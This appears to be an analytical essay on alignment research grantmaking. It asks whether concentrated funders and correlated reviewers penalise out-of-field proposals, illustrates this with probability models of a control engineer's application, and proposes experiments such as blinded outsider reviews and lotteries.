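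The evidence for the third premise comes almost entirely from other fields. The most convincing evidence on actual funding decisions is from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where novel proposals were 7–9% less likely to win than conventional ones with the same scores. If an alignment funder had the same penalty and accepted 20% of conventional proposals, it would accept about 18.4% of equally rated novel ones. About one in twelve of the novel proposals that would have won without the penalty would lose. A penalty of that size would narrow the field only a little, while one as large as the Swiss estimate could leave a research agenda unfunded. The biomedical evidence doesn't show which estimate is closer for alignment.

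Figures on what alignment funders pay for don't show whether they penalize novel proposals. By one blog post's count, evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024, and Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated fact-check, supports that count. The grants may be this narrow because the funder decided that the field needed better tests and sought them out, or because it received few good proposals on anything else. A researcher would need the rejected applications to find a novelty penalty.

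Some funders say they want risky, unfamiliar work. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund will be "tolerant of failure". The page for Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, a $1 million grant round in 2026, lists a reviewer who was looking for "weird maybe-cool ideas". A reviewer who accepts the risk of failure and likes novel ideas can still distrust a proposal from an engineer who uses none of the field's vocabulary.

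A dominant funder's preferences can also narrow the field before anyone submits a proposal. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A commenter on Mowshowitz's post wondered whether applicants should study the projects that usually win. If applicants drop their unusual ideas before applying, the range of funded projects would be narrow even if reviewers judged every proposal fairly.

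### Where a rejected applicant can go

Lewars, who advises large donors, thinks the number of funders is a poor test of concentration. He asks whether another funder could replace a grantee's main supporter if that supporter left, and believes that for many of Coefficient's grantees, none could. He admits to a conflict of interest, since he also runs a fund and would benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

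The result of his test depends on the size of the project. A researcher who needs $30,000 can apply to half a dozen funders, but a team that needs $5 million a year is asking for more than the Transformative AI Fund expects to give out in total in 2026, and well over half of what Manifund expects to give. Researchers can therefore pursue an agenda on small grants for years without ever getting enough money to show what a full team could do.

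Funders sometimes leave work to each other on purpose, which counts against the fourth premise. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Coefficient's main donors are often happy for more flexible donors to skip groups that the main donors already fund fully and support good projects that the main donors can't or won't fund. A refusal from Coefficient might then make another funder more interested in a project.

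Other funders have their own money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes two of them: a German fund with a €50 million commitment over three to seven years, and a joint DARPA and National Science Foundation programme that offers US universities about $1.5 million per project. Schmidt Sciences also supports academics, although the advisory board of its AI safety programme includes JueYan Zhang, who runs another fund on the bulletin's list.

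Lightcone Commons may also give rejected applicants a second chance without requiring a second proposal. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that the platform has imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and that no evaluator or funder can block another's grant. But the platform encourages evaluators to share their assessments with each other, so the second opinion may not be independent of the first.

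What nobody has published is the simplest fact about the fourth premise: how many rejected alignment applicants find money elsewhere within, say, a year.

### What changes outside biomedicine

Findings about NIH are averages over many panels, and Li found that the panels differed widely in how well they chose. Alignment has a handful of overlapping groups, which could resemble NIH's best panels or its worst. An average effect is a reasonable first guess about such a group, but it is weak evidence of how a few particular people behave.

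Most of the biomedical studies start with submitted applications. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, so much of its selection happens before a proposal exists. A grant officer who looks for founders among acquaintances could leave out a whole discipline without rejecting anyone from it. The same officer could also call ten control engineers and ask what they would do with a million dollars, which an NIH panel can't do.

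This kind of discretion let ARPA-E's directors choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about. But the directors knew about the disagreement from outside reviews. If an officer and the one colleague who approves the grant think alike, they may not find out that a third person would have been enthusiastic.

Newcomers to a mature science have a lot to catch up on, which partly justifies reviewers' doubts about them. Alignment is younger and has fewer established results, so a capable outsider may need less time to become useful. But insiders may know about failed approaches that no one wrote up, and a newcomer could spend a year repeating one.

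In biomedicine, citations offer a check on reviewers' judgement, though a flawed one. Alignment research has no agreed equivalent, partly because it aims to prevent failures in systems that may not exist yet. Alignment grantmakers may also hear little criticism. Linch writes in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that people may be scared to offer justified criticism when there are only one or two funders, and lists this among the reasons more funders would help. A small group of grantmakers could therefore hold a mistaken opinion for longer than an NIH study section, whose members rotate.

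### One proposal and two funders

Suppose a professor of control engineering wants to adapt the methods used to certify aircraft autopilots so that developers could prove limits on what an AI agent will do. Her colleagues consider this ordinary work, but alignment researchers find it unfamiliar, and each adviser in their circle has a 30% chance of recommending it. She applies to two funders, each of which asks three advisers and follows the majority.

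If both funders ask the same three reviewers, they reach the same decision. At least two of the three favour the proposal 22% of the time, so the applicant has a 22% chance of a grant, and her second application doesn't raise it.

If the second funder asks three other people from the same circle, her chance rises to 39%. The circle's opinion of control engineering hasn't changed, but she has a second chance of drawing two advisers who happen to like the proposal.

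If the second funder asks three people from outside the circle, each with a 60% chance of recommending the project, the applicant's chance of at least one grant is 72%. The rise from 22% to 39% comes from fresh noise in the reviews, and the rest comes from avoiding the circle's shared opinion. Outsiders could also like the project less than the circle does. If each had only a 10% chance of recommending it, her chance of at least one grant would be 24%.

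None of this shows that she should get the money. If her method can't work on AI agents, and any adviser, inside or outside the circle, has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, the project gets funded 10% of the time with shared advisers and 20% with separate ones. Lewars discusses this danger, usually called the unilateralist's curse. When funders can act alone, a harmful project needs only one willing funder, so it is more likely to get money when there are more funders. He proposes a handful of large funders that share their assessments. That would help with harmful projects, but funders that share their assessments too early end up with shared advisers again.

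### Which agendas are the outsiders?

How novel a proposal seems depends on what its reviewers already know. Critics of alignment funding who talk about neglected ideas often mean speculative theory, but small theory groups did reasonably well in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, whose recommenders included two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To reviewers with that background, the autopilot proposal may seem stranger than a new theorem about idealised agents, even though any engineering journal would treat the proposal as routine.

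This changes what the third premise should claim. If Coefficient's officers lean towards experiments and some of the fund's recommenders lean towards theory, both kinds of work have a sympathetic funder, and the agendas that lose out are those unfamiliar to both groups. Academics with such agendas can apply to Schmidt Sciences or a government programme. The worst-placed applicants may be those who are unfamiliar to the alignment pool and have no university post, and they are also the least likely to appear in anyone's data.

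Reviewers may also be harder on work close to their own, as they were in the Harvard experiment. An interpretability researcher who has seen twenty weak interpretability proposals might be tired of them and welcome the engineer. The error would then run in the opposite direction from the one the premise assumes. But alignment evaluators usually know who is applying, and their grants help decide which agendas grow. In both respects they are more like Li's NIH panels, which favoured related applicants, than like the Harvard reviewers.

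### Noise as protection

When only a few reviewers score each proposal, their disagreement may spread money across agendas even if the reviewers share a bias. For example, two agendas might have proposals that are equally good on average and vary in merit with a standard deviation of 1 on a ten-point scale. Reviewers unfairly take one point off every proposal from the second agenda, and each reviewer's individual error has a standard deviation of 2. The funder sets its bar so that 16% of the first agenda's proposals pass.

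With one reviewer per proposal, 16% of the first agenda's proposals pass and 7.4% of the second's. If the funder instead averages the scores of nine reviewers from the same pool, and moves the bar so that 16% of the first agenda's proposals still pass, the second agenda's pass rate falls to 3.4%. The bias is the same, but averaging reduces the noise that let some of the second agenda's proposals pass despite it. Adding reviewers from one pool, the usual remedy for low agreement, could therefore narrow the range of work a funder supports.

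Noise in review helps individual researchers with a disfavoured agenda stay in the field, but it is unlikely to give them a stable group. The extra grants go largely to lucky proposals, including bad ones, and a group needs several grants in a row. If each decision were an independent draw with a 7.4% chance of success, a team would win two in a row about one time in 180.

### Is the pool's knowledge worth its bias?

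At NIH, reviewers who worked close to an applicant's area seem to have improved decisions through their knowledge slightly more than they harmed them through favouritism. A funder that replaced its alignment specialists with outsiders might avoid an error the specialists share, but fund projects that any specialist would have recognised as hopeless.

Whether alignment reviewers use their knowledge is less certain. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender reports reading no application in full, seeing colleagues rely on AI-written summaries, and thinking that many of them were poorly prepared. The organisation that runs the fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 applications, and that they did divide up the work. Mowshowitz, who is more positive about the process, agrees that no one can keep so many applications in mind. Evaluators in a hurry are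 likely to rely on what their circle already thinks of an applicant. The funder then has the drawbacks of a small pool of evaluators without much of the expertise meant to justify it. Giving each evaluator fewer applications might help more than changing the evaluators.

### When rejection is right

Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned new donors that existing funders sometimes have a good reason for not supporting a fairly well-known project. They may know something about the applicant that they can't publish. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that, because of the winner's curse, a grantmaker who rates a project more highly than others do should take that as evidence that it is worse than it looks.

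Both warnings are sound when the other funders have examined the project and formed their opinions independently. If five peers' errors correlate at 0.5, the five are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent judges. A grantmaker who defers to them as if they were five independent judges will turn down good projects too readily. Widespread fear of adverse selection alone can also make the fourth premise true, because one funder's refusal then leads others to refuse.

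Some refusals also have little to do with merit. Scott Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications in his programme, which covers many causes besides AI. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he told the rest that many had great ideas and had lost for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a shortage of money or a lack of time to evaluate them properly. Linch's warning is about projects that are already fairly well known, so if funders have never heard of the control engineer, their failure to support her isn't evidence about her work.

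### Observations that would separate the explanations

Three accounts of a rejected out-of-field proposal predict different results:

| Observation | Reviewers scatter | Pool shares an unjustified dislike | Pool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewers from the same pool, who don't know the first decision | Many decisions change | Out-of-field work loses again | Weak work loses again |
| Reviewers from another pool | No agenda gains consistently | Out-of-field work scores higher | Out-of-field work still scores low |
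| Results of rejected projects that get money anyway | Similar across agendas | Out-of-field projects beat others with the same score | Out-of-field projects do no better than others with the same score |

A funder could combine the first two tests by choosing 20 out-of-field and 20 ordinary proposals, removing the names, and getting three reviews of each from its usual advisers and three from outsiders. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 240 reviews would measure the extra penalty that insiders give out-of-field proposals with a standard error of about 0.4 points, or somewhat more if each pool has shared opinions about particular proposals. A penalty of one point would probably show up, but one of a quarter of a point wouldn't. Insiders might still recognise some applicants from their ideas, and a gap wouldn't show which side was mistaken, since outsiders can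 be too generous to their own discipline.

A language model could make part of this cheaper. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that an AI system ranked a full set of applications in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. On more than 200 past applications, it identified the ones the organisation had funded as well as generalist reviewers did, though it shortlisted slightly different projects. A system that copied the reviewers' prejudices would also pass that test, so the AI system can suggest which proposals deserve another human reading but can't replace a second pool of reviewers.

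Some tests need only existing records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's staff could use its saved value curves to check whether unfamiliar proposals lose more support than others after recommenders read each other's notes. Outsiders would find this harder. Giving What We Can, a charity that evaluates funds for donors, approached eight funds in this area and completed fewer evaluations in 2026 than it had wanted, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

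The grantmaking.ai round offers a way to test the fourth premise. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* said that applications would be mostly public. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, 581 people or groups applied, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and 33 received money, so at least 58 had an endorsement but no grant. Anyone could sort the applications by agenda now and ask the applicants in a year who had funded their work. If out-of-field applicants had found other funding as often as the other applicants, that would be evidence against the fourth premise, at least for small projects.

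Finding out whether rejections were correct requires comparing results, and both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as success. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) gives an example of a fixed outcome. One forecast for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, comes true only if two congressional or agency documents cite findings the group publishes after August 2026. That outcome is hard to reinterpret later, but a group working on theorems would fail to meet it however good its work was. Each research agenda would need its own outcome, such as a proof that independent mathematicians accept or a method that a developer adopts.

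Funders could then choose among rejected proposals by lottery, funding some out-of-field projects and some ordinary ones with the same scores. If 20% of one group succeeded and 10% of the other, the study would need about 200 projects in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At grantmaking.ai's average of about $30,000 per project, the grants would cost about $12 million, a little over 1% of what Coefficient expects to give this year. The results would apply only to small projects. A $30,000 grant might pay for the control engineer's first few months, but it couldn't show what her agenda would achieve with a staff of twenty.
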